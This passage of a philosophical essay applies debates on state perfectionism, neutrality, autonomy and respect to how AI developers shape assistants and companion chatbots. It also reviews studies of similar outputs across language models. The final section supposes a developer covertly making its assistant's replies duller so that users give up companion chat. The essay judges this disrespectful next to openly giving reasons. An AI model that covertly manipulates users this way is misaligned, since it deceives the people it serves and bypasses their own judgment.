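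In the later paper *Political perfectionism and spheres of state neutrality* (2024), Wall discusses religion, language and speech, and makes a perfectionist case for the state to be neutral in some areas of life and not others. His position is still perfectionist because what neutrality requires in each area depends on controversial judgments about human goods. It would allow a developer, for instance, to be strictly even-handed about religion while taking a view on whether its users should learn things.

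### "Most, if not all"

Chan's judgments about friendship and drug addiction seem to apply to everyone. Mang (2013), in *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism*, thinks they probably have exceptions. Human relationships may have no value for some hermits, and a few rock musicians or novelists may need hard drugs to do their best work. He proposes saying instead that human relationships contribute to the good life of "most, if not all" people, and that hard-drug addiction harms most people, if not all.

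A qualified judgment is a claim about what is good for people. It could be true even if most of them denied it, so an opinion poll can't establish it. Mang supports the judgment about relationships by observing that friends relieve boredom and loneliness, make good news better by sharing it, and help with difficult projects, and that people usually value their friends for their own sake. A hedonist could accept all of these points except perhaps the last. The judgment is more secure because it doesn't depend on any one theory of the good. It is less clear whether developers could find comparable support for judgments about new technology.

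Quong objects that a state can rarely make fine distinctions between citizens, so its policies will treat the exceptions like everyone else. An assistant can adapt better to individuals. If a user explains that solitude suits them, it can change its suggestions from then on, which a public information campaign can't do.

In 2013 Mang held that everyone should accept qualified judgments "beyond reasonable doubt". Another perfectionist, Collis Tahzib, complained that moderate perfectionists had never explained what they meant by saying that reasonable people couldn't reject a judgment. Tahzib's solution is to define reasonable citizens as people who accept the value of moral, intellectual and artistic excellence. Mang objects that this is nearly circular, since anyone who disagrees is defined as unreasonable. He now holds the weaker view that perfectionists needn't show that any of their judgments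 is beyond reasonable rejection. A judgment need only be convincing, widely accepted, not highly controversial, and independent of any comprehensive doctrine.

The new standard is more believable, but it makes government action harder to justify. If no rational person could reject a judgment, a neutralist would have no grounds for complaint when a government acted on it. Under the new standard, reasonable people may reject the judgment, so the government has to justify acting on it to them in some other way.

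Mang's other answer is pluralistic promotion, which means supporting many goods at once. Mang compares the state to a college that charges every student a fee. A student who plans to do a doctorate gets nothing from the workshops on job interviews, but may well get a scholarship. It would be odd for that student to complain about the workshops without considering everything else the fee pays for. A hermit gains nothing from policies that support friendship, but may benefit more than most people from support for literature or the countryside. Mang doesn't extend this to religions. A state can't sensibly promote Christianity one year and Islam the next, because their claims are incompatible, whereas friendship and art are compatible.

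### Gaus's objection

The American philosopher Gerald Gaus thought shared values were not enough to justify a policy. According to Mang, Gaus began from the principle that anyone who coerces free and equal people owes them a justification, and concluded that a law is justified only if every rational and reflective citizen has a conclusive reason to accept it. Mang calls this the conclusiveness requirement. Gaus's example was smoking. Nearly everyone values both health and pleasure, but people disagree about how much ill health a given pleasure is worth. Some of them therefore have no conclusive reason to accept a policy against smoking, even though they share all the values behind it. Gaus thought almost every perfectionist policy would fail for the same reason.

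Mang first answers that a government can promote a good without ranking it against others. Supporting friendship doesn't imply that art matters less. Some goods, such as courage and knowledge, have no serious competitor, since hardly anyone tries to live better through cowardice or ignorance. Solitude may compete with friendship, but Mang argues that relationships matter a great deal to most citizens, while solitude matters that much to fewer. A government forced to choose should therefore support relationships, and it needn't hold that solitude is worth less in itself.

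Perfectionist policies are funded by compulsory taxes, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that if all state action is coercive, supposedly non-coercive perfectionism is indirectly coercive. Mang responds by comparing two policies that affect John, an adult for whom art has no value. Under the first, John must attend art classes five times a week for three years or go to prison. Under the second, a small part of his taxes pays for museums and voluntary classes. John has a serious complaint against the first policy, but the second leaves him free to live as he likes, benefits most of his fellow citizens, and belongs to a larger programme from which he also gains.

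This gives John a good reason to accept the museums, but not the conclusive one Gaus asked for. John could care about his fellow citizens and still think the money would do them more good if they kept it, and Mang doesn't show that this would be irrational.

He may not need to, because the requirement is very demanding. Thoughtful people also disagree about how to weigh safety against convenience, but few would conclude that speed limits are unjustified. A defender of Gaus could reply, probably correctly, that everybody prefers almost any speed limit to none, whereas some people would rather have no museum than pay for one. But some people would also rather have no public park or weather service than pay for it, so a neutralist who relies on Gaus has to be willing to give up services like these as well as museums.

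Discouraging a way of life is harder to defend than promoting a good because, unlike promotion, it involves ranking goods. Mang accepts that a campaign against hard drugs assumes that health and other goods outweigh the pleasures of addiction for a large majority. The assumption is plausible because addiction tends to damage health, clear thinking and friendships together, so people who weigh those goods very differently will still reach the same verdict. Moderate smoking mainly damages health, so the verdict depends on how much someone enjoys it. Mang's answer to Gaus therefore works best for habits that damage many goods at once. The companion user has a job and neglects nobody, so their habit isn't of this kind.

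### Three judgments a developer might use

A developer can use Chan's and Mang's conditions, together with Wall's principle, to roughly sort judgments about the good. A judgment should be independent of any comprehensive doctrine, sound for most people if not all, and widely accepted, and it shouldn't rank ideals that reason can't rank.

"Close relationships matter" passes once Mang's qualification is added. Christians, Confucians and atheists can all accept it, and there are good reasons to think it true of nearly everyone. It would support an assistant that takes an interest when the companion user mentions a friend. But it doesn't determine how many friends anyone should have, or whether this user would be better off spending Tuesday evening with friends.

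The claim that AI companionship is worthless fails because it is highly controversial, even though it needn't depend on a comprehensive doctrine. Many of the companion users in Elon University's survey considered their chatbot a friend, and most felt better at least sometimes after talking with it. These users could be wrong about friendship. Mang suggests that when people disagree about whether a particular good has any value, they should look at the features that make goods of that kind valuable. In human relationships, he finds that these include comfort and help with difficult projects, and a chatbot can provide some of each. It is much more doubtful that there is anyone there to care about the user, but calling AI companionship worthless denies the value of the comfort and help too. A developer could more easily defend the narrower claim that, for most people, a chatbot can't replace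 close human relationships, although that claim would need its own evidence.

"Reading beats gaming" fails for a different reason, because it isn't sound as a general claim. It may well be widely accepted, at least among parents, but Mang insists that a judgment must be sound as well as popular, since otherwise officials could act on a widespread racial prejudice. Reading includes both *Middlemarch* and celebrity gossip, and gaming includes both slot-machine apps and strategy games that friends have played together for years. A life full of reading and a life full of gaming can each contain knowledge, skill and friendship in different amounts, and we probably can't use reason to rank the two in general. Wall's principle then implies that an assistant suggesting ways to spend a free evening should be as willing to recommend a good game as a good novel. It could still act on the judgment that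 gaming until one loses sleep, work and friends is bad for most people, if not all, because that habit, like addiction, damages several goods at once.

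## Does valuing autonomy require keeping worthless options open?

A developer might be quite sure that a habit is bad for most or even all people and still hesitate to design against it, because people lead their own lives partly by making their own choices, including bad ones. Joseph Raz put autonomy at the centre of his political philosophy, but he thought it was a poor reason to protect bad options. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that autonomy is valuable as part of a good life, and that losing a worthless option takes away nothing that makes autonomy valuable.

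### The pit and the island

Raz describes autonomous people as part authors of their own lives. They need the mental abilities to form and carry out plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation.

He uses two stories to explain what makes a range adequate. The Man in the Pit has fallen down a hole with enough food and water to keep him alive. His only choices are minor ones, such as whether to eat now or later and whether to sleep or stay awake. The Hounded Woman lives on a small island with a fierce animal that constantly hunts her. Her decisions are important, since a wrong one could kill her, but she can never think about anything except staying alive. Neither can do much to shape their own life, because the man's choices are too trivial and the woman's leave no room for projects of her own.

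In *Autonomy and Options*, a paper about the range of choice that autonomy requires, Wall supposes that the man fell into the pit through bad luck and that nobody pushed or tricked him. If he still lacks autonomy, then people need worthwhile things to do, as well as protection from interference, to be autonomous.

Raz proposes a test for whether people have enough options. Over a lifetime, their options must let them exercise all the capacities that humans have an innate drive to exercise, or leave any of them undeveloped. He mentions drives to move about, stimulate the senses, use the imagination and the affections, and occupy the mind. On this test, variety matters more than number. An app with a thousand companion characters adds little variety, because talking to any of them exercises much the same capacities.

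Wall finds the test too easy to pass. The Old Order Amish have plenty to occupy their bodies, minds and affections, but he doubts that their community offers the range of options that autonomy requires. The test also leaves out people's existing commitments. Wall imagines a man who has organised his life around a family farm. If the market drives small farms out of business, he may have many other occupations open to him, but he can't carry on with the life he chose. Wall calls the farm a vital option, meaning one that a particular person needs to continue the life they have chosen. Because people's histories differ, a range that is adequate for one person may be inadequate for another.

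### Counting pebbles

Raz wrote that "autonomy is valuable only if exercised in pursuit of the good". He thought we want people to run their own lives because we want those lives to go well, and that choosing a worthless activity doesn't make it good. He even thought that a person who freely chooses to do evil leads a worse life than one who does it under pressure.

Wall discusses a milder example from Raz, in which a man spends his time counting pebbles on a beach. The man presumably thinks this has a point. Because it doesn't, he isn't getting what he really wants, and on Raz's view he would lose nothing of value if he could no longer do it.

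Some philosophers sympathetic to Raz think he went too far. The chapter *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* concludes that two of his claims are too strong: that autonomy has value only in pursuit of the good, and that bad options make no difference to its value. Wall largely agrees with Raz about the pebbles but thinks that turning down a bad option can make someone more autonomous. A student who could get an essay from an assistant in a minute, and decides to write it anyway, has made a choice that a student without an assistant never faces. But this is a weak argument for supplying bad options because, as Wall says, people always have plenty of opportunities to choose poorly, so nobody needs to make a special effort to provide more.

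Wall's other example is a stronger objection. In Bernard Williams's telling, the painter Paul Gauguin abandons his family to go to Polynesia and paint his masterpieces. Leaving his family is wrong, but the painting is worthwhile, and Gauguin has already given much of his life to it. Wall thinks Gauguin has a real interest in having this option, but no claim that anyone should provide it. The case shows that an option can be bad in one respect and still contribute to a valuable, autonomous life.

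Most of what people do with AI assistants is mixed in a similar way, though usually without the wrongdoing. The companion user's three hours contain comfort, conversation and probably some wasted time. Raz can say that nothing of value is lost when people can no longer count pebbles, because counting pebbles has no value. But a developer that removes the option of an evening that is merely less good than the alternatives does take away something of value, even if the user still has an adequate range of better things to do. To rely on Raz's claim, the developer would have to show that the option is worthless, which is much harder than showing that it is second best.

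### What happens to the harm principle

According to John Stuart Mill's harm principle, governments may coerce people only to stop them from harming others. Mill defended it partly by arguing that individuality is an essential part of a good life. He wrote that a person's own way of arranging their existence is best "because it is his own mode". Like perfectionists, he started from a view about the good, and he used it to defend a strict limit on what governments may do for people's own good.

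The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions why individuality should take priority over everything else in a good life. A government that wants its citizens to live well may do better to ban a dangerous drug if the ban would stop many people from ruining their lives and frustrate the individuality of only a few.

Raz avoids this difficulty by basing the harm principle on an autonomy principle, which requires governments to respect people's autonomy and to create and maintain the conditions for it. For Raz, harming someone includes reducing their opportunities or frustrating their projects. He still holds that only preventing harm can justify coercion, but he counts harm that people do to themselves, and he thinks that denying people the options they are due can also harm them. The harm principle had mainly limited what governments could do, but Raz's version also requires them to provide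 things. A government that taxes its citizens to pay for colleges, for example, is preventing harm even if none of those citizens has injured anyone.

Even if counting pebbles is a worthless option, Raz objects to the means of banning it. Prison deprives people of good options as well as bad ones, and coercion violates their independence, so the pebble counter would lose far more than the chance to count pebbles under a ban enforced by prison.

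That answer protects people from governments much better than it protects users from developers. A company that withdraws a feature doesn't imprison anyone, and the user's other options remain. Raz's reasons for limiting coercion therefore have little force against a change to an assistant, and a user who objects has to argue that the feature was worth having.

### Quong's dilemma

Raz's theory seems to let institutions promote the good for the sake of freedom, but Quong argues that this combination is unstable. Suppose everyone has an adequate range of options and nobody coerces or manipulates them. Their autonomy is then secure whether they go to a string quartet or watch a sitcom, so autonomy gives the government no reason to favour the quartet, and it may as well be neutral. If it subsidises the quartet anyway, it seems to assume that people would spend the money badly if they kept it.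 Quong calls that low opinion of people's judgment paternalist.

A developer that trains its assistant to coax students into writing their own essays faces the same choice. If the students are already free to do so, the developer can't easily claim to be securing their autonomy. It could instead claim to be improving their lives, but that implies they are managing their lives badly.

Sarajlic (2015), in *Are liberal perfectionism and neutrality mutually exclusive?*, argues that Quong's own assumptions about personal autonomy undermine his position. Quong holds that it is incoherent to defend neutrality by appealing to a controversial ideal of the good life, and that liberal perfectionists can't avoid paternalism. Sarajlic rejects both claims. He thinks perfectionism and neutrality can converge, so someone might favour neutral institutions because of a view about what makes lives good. If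 he is right, concern for autonomy can lead a perfectionist to neutrality in some area without refuting perfectionism. Mill's defence of the harm principle is similar, since he limited the government for the sake of individuality.

On Raz's account, autonomy depends not only on being left alone but also on things that people can't supply for themselves. For example, no single resident can build a library, however wisely they manage their money, so a town can build one without assuming that anyone has been choosing badly. If autonomy required only being left alone, any attempt to improve people's options would look like a correction of their choices.

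Wall replies to the other half of the dilemma, although he isn't discussing Quong. He imagines Henry, who already has an adequate range of options but would be interested in one more. Anyone who cares about Henry's autonomy has some reason to offer it, because an adequate range isn't necessarily the best one. Concern for autonomy can therefore still give reasons to add options once everyone has enough.

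These replies justify adding options much better than they justify steering people among the options they already have. A developer can offer a good essay tutor to support students' autonomy without having a low opinion of anyone. If the developer also makes finished essays harder to get so that more students will use the tutor, it needs a further reason, and Quong's suspicion about what that reason implies is still fair.

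Neutralists can also protect choice without adopting Raz's ideal. Place (2025), in *Can Political Liberals Have a Coherent Position on AI and Work?*, recommends that they appeal to Rawls's moral powers. One of these is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, which everybody has an interest in keeping, whatever they value. Place discusses food couriers who take their orders from an algorithm. One courier found the job technically dull but loved the traffic, the new streets and the restaurants. The researcher who reported the interview concluded that couriers' sense of autonomy was an illusion. Place objects that this verdict imposes a contested ideal of autonomy on people who don't share it, and he wants to leave workers free to trade control over their tasks for other things they care about.

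The companion user could likewise trade a busier social life for calm evenings. A neutralist who followed Place would object only if the companion left the user unable to reconsider how they live. Raz would also object in that case, because this loss would damage the mental abilities that autonomy requires.

### What an assistant could do to mental abilities

A student who never writes essays will probably not become good at writing them. This alone doesn't make the student less autonomous in Raz's sense, because his test explicitly allows for some undeveloped capacities. A person who can't draw or do long division may still be fully in charge of their life.

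The abilities that everyone needs are more general. They include comparing options, noticing bad arguments, and sticking to a plan after the first enthusiasm has gone. Essays are one way to practise them, but the student might also do so by running a band, which involves handling money, meeting deadlines and working through disagreements. The danger is greater for someone who does whatever an assistant suggests about which job to take, whether to end a relationship and what to text back.

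Suppose someone who delegates every decision to an AI assistant has thought carefully about the arrangement and prefers it. Mill faced a comparable problem with polygamous marriage among the Mormons, which he condemned as a form of bondage for women although he believed they entered it freely. Wall uses the example to distinguish an autonomously chosen life from an autonomous one, in which a person continues to make their own decisions. He thinks the second is what contributes to well-being, though he allows that autonomous people may bind themselves in many ways, such as by marrying. By this standard, the person who delegates every decision has chosen a life with little autonomy, while someone who delegates only their holiday bookings has given up almost no autonomy.

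To find out whether assistants weaken the general abilities, researchers have to see how people reason once the assistant is gone. The quality of assisted work can't show this, because the assistant may have done most of a good essay. Figures on how common the practice is, such as HEPI's, show how many students might be at risk but not whether any of them think less well than before. A decline in one narrow skill would also be weak evidence, unless people needed that skill to plan their lives or lost others along with it.

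### Do different assistants suggest different things?

Assistants could also affect the range of options people have. They rarely prevent anyone from doing anything, but many people ask them for ideas, and an option is of little use to someone who never thinks of it. If different companies' assistants all suggest the same few things, switching between them won't help much.

Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that language models often repeat themselves and one another. They tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, and models of different sizes and from different families gave similar answers, sometimes sharing whole phrases. In their best-known example, they asked 25 models, 50 times each, for a metaphor about time, and reported that the answers formed just two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

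In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They dispute the description but agree that the answers are concentrated. Of their 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river. Only 13.6% used a weaver, fewer than used a sculptor or a pickpocket, and many other comparisons, such as a glacier and a candle, were rarer. They also tried 11 other topics and found time among the least varied, so the example makes models look more alike than they usually are.

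Schaeffer and colleagues' more important objection concerns how Jiang and colleagues measured similarity. Jiang and colleagues turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compared the lists, and treated scores above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues found that when they paired answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, between 20% and 32% of the pairs also scored above 0.8. Two answers to one question share a topic and a format, which raises their score regardless of their content. The original study's pairs still passed the threshold two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. But that study had no human answers for comparison, and many people asked for a metaphor about time would probably mention rivers too.

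The most detailed comparison is Qiu, Hu and colleagues' *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which collected at least 30 answers from each of 18 models to each of 279 open-ended requests and compared them on 25 measures. On its scale, a score of 1 means an answer from another model is as similar as a second answer from the same model, and 0 means it is no more similar than a random answer to a random request. The models' answers were similar in overall meaning, scoring 0.905, but much less similar in wording, scoring 0.341 on one standard measure of overlap.

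The overall-meaning score probably exaggerates the similarity between models. When Qiu and colleagues had people rate 90 pairs of answers, the ratings for meaning correlated only moderately with that kind of score (0.417) and more strongly with a sentence-by-sentence comparison (0.606). The similarity between models was lower on the sentence-by-sentence measure, but still high (0.805).

They also followed five families of models from 2024 to 2026. Of the measures that changed significantly, 17 of 22 showed a model's answers becoming more like one another, and 14 of 21 showed different models' answers becoming less alike. Someone who always uses one assistant may therefore be getting a narrower range of answers than before, and consulting several is a little more useful than it was.

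Some similarity will probably remain as long as companies build models in similar ways. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points to overlapping web text, similar designs and similar training methods. These can make models alike even if no developer prefers rivers or has any view about how people should live.

Choosing a metaphor is different from choosing a way of life, and these studies compared what models wrote without following what users went on to write or do, so they don't show that anyone's range of options has become inadequate. But they suggest that someone who asks several companies' assistants for one idea about how to spend a free year may get much the same idea from each. This may be easy to remedy. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the request reliably made answers more varied. In their experiment on metaphors for time, 132 answers offered a list of metaphors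 instead of a single one, and 26 of the 37 comparisons they identified appeared only in those lists. An assistant that offers four suggestions by default, and tries to make the fourth unusual, would widen the range that users consider without ranking any way of life above another.

### When other providers remain

Suppose a developer decides that romantic chat is a poor way to spend an evening and removes it from its assistant, while a dozen competitors still offer it. Most users' options hardly change, because they can download another app. The competitors also limit the damage if the developer was mistaken about romantic chat.

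Removing romantic chat also does little to benefit the users who wanted it, because they will mostly get it elsewhere. It may help most those who would rather not be tempted. Wall compares some options to the Sirens' songs, because they draw people away from plans they would like to keep. Someone who has resolved to spend less time on romantic chat may have more control over their life if their everyday assistant doesn't offer it. But the option may lead another person to reconsider their plans for good reasons, and Wall accepts that people have an interest in being open to such changes.

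Other providers give users much less protection from a mistaken restriction when they all impose the same one. They might do so because they trained their models on similar data, or because they follow the same fashionable opinion about what is good for people. If every major assistant refused romantic chat, a mistake about its value would affect nearly everybody who wanted it. A developer therefore has to consider what its competitors are doing before claiming that its own restriction takes little away from users.

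Competitors also don't help much if the option is vital to someone. The companion user may have spent two years talking with one character, who has a particular manner and a record of their conversations. A rival's character might be just as charming but would have no history with the user. Like the farmer, this user loses the chance to continue something they have built part of their life around. That gives them an interest in keeping the character, but not necessarily a claim to it. Wall thinks an interest grounds a claim only if it is weighty enough to justify imposing duties on others, and a company may not have a duty to pay for running an old product indefinitely. The company could still stop offering the characters to new users while letting existing users keep theirs for some time, or help existing users move their records elsewhere.

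It makes little difference to the user's options whether the company removed the character because it disapproved or because the product was losing money. Wall thinks unjustified interference makes a person's remaining options somewhat worse than the same loss through natural causes would, especially when the interference comes from somebody close to them, such as a spouse or an employer. But he considers the difference vanishingly small when the state interferes, because most people's dealings with it are impersonal. Most people's dealings with a software company are impersonal too, even if their conversations with its product are not. Any further complaint about the company's disapproval concerns how the company regards the user, rather than the user's options.

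## Does favouring some ways of life insult people who live otherwise?

Suppose a developer makes its AI companion duller because it thinks people could spend their evenings better. A user with a dozen other chatbots to choose from may still resent this and complain that the developer looks down on them. Neutralists make the same complaint against governments, and they can make it without denying that some lives are better than others. They think a government that acts on a judgment about the good disrespects people who reasonably disagree, even if the judgment is correct.

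### The argument from respect

The philosopher Charles Larmore gives an influential version of this argument in *The Moral Basis of Political Liberalism* (1999). He starts from people's ability to think and act on reasons. A government that relies on threats alone uses this ability only to make people comply, by giving them reason to fear a fine. It doesn't appeal to their judgment of the rule itself, though the lawmakers relied on their own judgment in making it, and so it treats them merely as means. Larmore concludes that a government respects people only if its coercive principles are as justifiable to them as to the lawmakers.

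He combines this with the claim that reasonable people disagree about how to live. Reasonable people, in his sense, think and talk in good faith and use their ordinary powers of reason as well as they can. He observes that they tend to disagree more about the good life the longer they discuss it. A rule that depends on a disputed view of the good life will therefore lack a justification for some people who have reasoned well. If a town shuts its shops on Sundays because Sunday is holy, an atheist shopkeeper can understand the reason but can't share it, so only the fine gives him a reason to close. Larmore infers that the basic principles of political life must rest on reasons that people can share despite their different views of the good.

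Respect for persons is itself a moral ideal that some people reject, as Larmore accepts. On his account, we look for agreement because we value respect, so our reason for valuing respect isn't that everyone agrees on it. In *Respect for Persons* (2005) he adds that an idea such as equal human dignity can come from particular religious and cultural traditions and still apply to everyone. That seems right, but a perfectionist could say the same about the value of friendship or knowledge.

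Larmore's argument also covers less than many neutralists want. It concerns force, and he notes that we disapprove of many things without thinking that anyone may use force to stop them. Even within politics he applies it chiefly to constitutional principles, and he allows that citizens voting on ordinary laws may sometimes appeal to controversial ideals of the good. He asks for much less than Gaus, who wanted every citizen to have a conclusive reason to accept each law. A town can subsidise a theatre without violating Larmore's principle, and an assistant that suggests phoning a friend doesn't violate it either. Neutralists who object to measures like these have to find disrespect in something other than force.

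### Respect for people and respect for their views

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum finds the insult in how a government treats people's beliefs. She agrees that we owe respect to persons and not to their doctrines. But in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she calls doctrines "so deeply a part of people's search for the meaning of life" that a government can't publicly denigrate them without suggesting that the people who hold them are worth less than other citizens. If a ministry put up posters calling the contemplative life a waste, it would insult nuns even if it left them free to live that way.

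Raz and others reply that people can change their minds when they meet new evidence or a better argument, so a government can respect someone's ability to reason while thinking they have reached the wrong conclusion. Wall's encyclopedia entry distinguishes two things that a government might have to respect.

A government can respect a person's rational powers, including the power to examine and revise a conception of the good. A government that does so may still favour a sound ideal, provided it gives citizens valid reasons. The political theorist William Galston thought that explaining your reasons to people was a way of respecting them. Larmore accepts in a footnote that this is a kind of respect, though he thinks liberals need a different kind when they justify the use of force.

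Respect can also be owed to a person's views, right or wrong. On this understanding, a government must respect a view if the person reached it by thinking reasonably enough and it is part of their sense of who they are. The identity condition alone leaves governments a good deal of freedom. A Quaker's pacifism is probably central to their identity, but few people define themselves by a taste for fizzy drinks, so a campaign against fizzy drinks would insult hardly anyone.

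The same activity can be central to one person's life and peripheral to another's. One user of an AI companion may think of three hours of chat much as other people think of television, while another may consider the character a partner and have arranged a life around it. A developer can't tell these users apart by counting hours, and a policy for all users will affect both.

### How reasonable must a view be?

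If governments must respect views that people have reached by thinking reasonably enough, then which views they must respect depends on what counts as enough. Wall compares three standards. The most demanding requires people to proportion their beliefs to the evidence, watch for new evidence, and still hold the view after critical reflection. A moderate standard requires only that the view be minimally consistent, fit the evidence people already have, and change when they become aware of more. The least demanding standard, which Wall associates with Nussbaum, protects any view that comes from a person's efforts to find meaning or value in life.

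Suppose the companion user believes that the character loves them and misses them when they are away. To meet the demanding standard, they would have to learn something about how chatbots work and still hold the belief. On the moderate standard, it might be enough that they had never come across evidence against it. On Nussbaum's standard, the belief qualifies as long as it is part of their search for meaning. A different user, who knows that the character is software but finds the conversations calming and prefers them to dinner parties, could probably meet all three standards. The argument from respect therefore protects this second user best, and a developer is likely to find them the hardest to persuade.

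Wall thinks neutralists face a difficulty wherever they set the standard of reasoning that a view must meet to earn neutral treatment. If they set it high, they can explain why the power to reason deserves respect, but many people's views will fall short, and a government may then favour more reasonable views over those. If they set it low, the government must be neutral about nearly every view, but it becomes hard to see why respect for reasoning should protect views that owe little to it, such as a life plan drawn from astrology.

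According to Wall's *Perfectionism, Reasonableness, and Respect* (2014), Nussbaum argues that neutralists cannot sharply distinguish their account of respect from a perfectionist one if they judge people partly by how well they handle evidence. Wall agrees that this follows, but welcomes it. He argues that any adequate account of respect has to consider how people reason, so perfectionists can offer an attractive account too.

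A neutralist could defend the low standard by saying that officials have no business grading citizens' beliefs. That is a sensible worry about officials, who may be biased or incompetent, and a perfectionist can share it. But it doesn't show that a well-founded judgment would be disrespectful.

Respect for people's rational powers seems the better account of what we owe those we disagree with. Friends argue for years about religion, careers and partners without denying one another's worth. But Nussbaum is right that contempt is insulting even when it is backed by reasons. A developer could publish its evidence that most people do better with some human company without suggesting that those who prefer chatbots are pathetic.

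### Equal status

Quong explains the insult differently. He thinks that paternalism essentially involves a negative judgment about someone's ability to advance their own interests. Treating an adult as if they lacked this ability, even temporarily, can "demean or diminish" their moral status (quoted in *Paternalism at a Distance*). Citizens are equals partly because each can form, pursue and revise a conception of the good. Quong argues that if a government steers them towards better pursuits, it presumes that some of them can't fully do this.

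*Paternalism at a Distance* points out that it is hard to see how acting on a well-supported judgment about someone's abilities could be wrong merely because the judgment is unflattering. If a friend always underestimates how long it takes to reach the airport, you can tell them to leave earlier without treating them as an inferior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that governments also enforce laws on people who have made mistakes about justice. A tax law doesn't imply that everyone who voted against it lacks a sense of justice, so a campaign against gambling needn't imply that gamblers can't run their lives.

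Quong could answer that a tax settles what people owe one another, whereas an evening at home is mainly one person's own affair. That difference makes overruling someone about their evening more presumptuous than overruling them about tax. But it is a much weaker objection to a suggestion, because the person still makes the decision.

Matthew Kramer, a legal and political philosopher, compares governments that try to improve their citizens to a village busybody. In *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism* (2019), Tahzib describes Kramer's example of a woman who hands out homemade fudge to inspire her neighbours to live properly. Nobody has to take the fudge, and she may be right about her neighbours, but their lives are none of her business. Tahzib replies that this assumes what Kramer needs to prove, because if the state has a duty to help people live well, as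 Tahzib, Raz and Wall believe, then how they live is partly its business. This reply works only for institutions that have such a duty.

### Self-respect

Even a government that means no insult may damage people's opinion of themselves. Rawls counted the social conditions of self-respect among the things that everyone needs, whatever their conception of the good. He thought self-respect included both a secure conviction that one's plan of life is worth carrying out and confidence in one's ability to do so. If a town celebrates its opera lovers and treats its bingo players as a problem, the bingo players may begin to doubt that their pleasures are worth having.

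Wall replies that people have an interest in merited self-respect. They want their lives to be worthwhile, and firmly believing so is no substitute. Someone who has given thirty years to a fraudulent guru may have all the conviction that Rawls's account of self-respect requires, yet most of us would pity them. The example is persuasive, but a neutralist can't replace Rawls's idea of self-respect with Wall's without also accepting that institutions may judge which lives deserve self-respect, which is what the two sides disagree about.

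Kramer tries to stay closer to Rawls. As Reiff (2022) explains in *Neutrality and Excellence*, Kramer thinks governments should support certain kinds of excellence because these help to make every citizen's self-respect warranted. *Arts, Excellence, and Warranted Self-Respect* defends this position, which Kramer calls aspirational perfectionism. People who live in York may feel better about themselves because of its cathedral, even if they aren't religious, have never helped repair it and don't imagine that they deserve any credit for it. A person's life includes their relationships and surroundings as well as their own deeds, so the achievements of their society can make that life better.

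Great achievements can also make people feel small. The essay answers that such envy and despondency are understandable but unwarranted, whereas pride in one's society can be warranted. This is a weak answer to Rawls, who worried about how people would actually feel, because telling a discouraged bingo player that the discouragement is unwarranted won't do much to console them.

Kramer's theory also does not support a developer that wants to change how people spend their evenings. It would justify cheap concert tickets because full halls keep composers and musicians in work. In Kramer's view, any improvement in the audience's taste is a welcome by-product, but a government that aimed at it would be meddling. Reiff even thinks the theory is compatible with neutrality and would rather call it a form of liberalism.

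### Independence and endorsement

Ronald Dworkin, the American legal philosopher, held that people have a right to ethical independence. He accepted that everybody is subject to other people's examples and exhortations. But he thought this environment should be "created organically by the decisions of millions of people", and that political majorities shouldn't impose their decisions about it on everyone.

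Wall distinguishes two things a government might do without coercion. It can help people make up their own minds, or encourage them to choose the more valuable pursuits. Only the second seems to offend against independence. An assistant does the first if it shows the companion user how they spent the past month and asks whether they are happy with it, and the second if it recommends fewer hours with the companion. Perfectionists reply that people have rights over decisions that shape a whole life, such as whom to marry, but that these rights don't protect them from every attempt to promote the good. A suggestion about how to spend Tuesday evening hardly threatens such a right, though pressure to give up a companion one regards as a partner might.

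Other critics say that promoting the good fails in its aim of improving people's lives. The endorsement constraint holds that an activity improves a person's life only if that person accepts its value. The philosopher Will Kymlicka argued that nobody's life goes better when it is led from the outside according to values they don't hold. Religious worship is the most convincing example, since kneeling in church probably does little for someone who thinks worship is nonsense.

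Wall thinks the argument generalises too far from cases like worship. The argument also depends on what endorsement means. Suppose a tax break draws people with no opinion about art into museums. If endorsement means affirming the value of art, the visits do them no good until their opinions change. If it is enough that they don't feel alienated from what they are doing, they may benefit from the first visit. The weaker version is more believable, because people often come to value things only after doing them for a while, but it also permits far more encouragement.

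Hurka observes that the constraint is mainly an objection to pushing people into particular activities. Closing off a bad option is different, because people can still choose among the remaining options according to their own values. For example, a developer that removed romantic chat wouldn't be making users take up any particular activity in its place.

Dworkin replied to this too. He thought that living well means responding skilfully to the challenge one's life presents, and he denied that the challenge is improved when others have "narrowed, simplified, and bowdlerized" it in advance. Yet few people would think their lives less of an achievement because nobody had ever offered them heroin, so Hurka's point holds if the option really is bad. But the companion user values the comfort and conversation in their evenings. If the developer takes these away and the user watches television they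 don't much like, they have lost a good they endorsed and gained very little.

### Giving reasons or quietly becoming dull

Suppose a developer thinks the companion user would be better off spending more time with other people. It could train the assistant to raise the subject openly. The assistant might mention that a friend can help in ways that software can't, recall that the user used to enjoy climbing with a colleague, and ask what the user thinks. Or the developer could make the assistant's replies gradually shorter and flatter in the evenings, without telling anyone, so that the user gets bored and goes out.

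If respect is owed to people's rational powers, the open assistant is acceptable as long as its reasons are good and the user can answer them. The silent change is disrespectful, because the user gets no reasons and can't examine a judgment they don't know about. If respect is also owed to people's views, the silent change is wrong whenever the user's attachment is central to their identity and reasonable enough to deserve respect. The open suggestion may then be wrong too, since it also favours a different way of living.

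Nussbaum's emphasis on public denigration is awkward here because the silent developer seems to avoid the insult for as long as it keeps its secret. A neutralist would do better to say, in line with Quong's account, that acting on the judgment is disrespectful whether or not anyone hears of it. Both designs imply that the user is making a mistake, but the silent one also implies that there is no point in discussing it with them, which comes much closer to denying that they can run their own life.

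The endorsement constraint also favours the open assistant. A user convinced by its reasons will go climbing because they see some value in it, while one who has merely become bored may go without seeing any.

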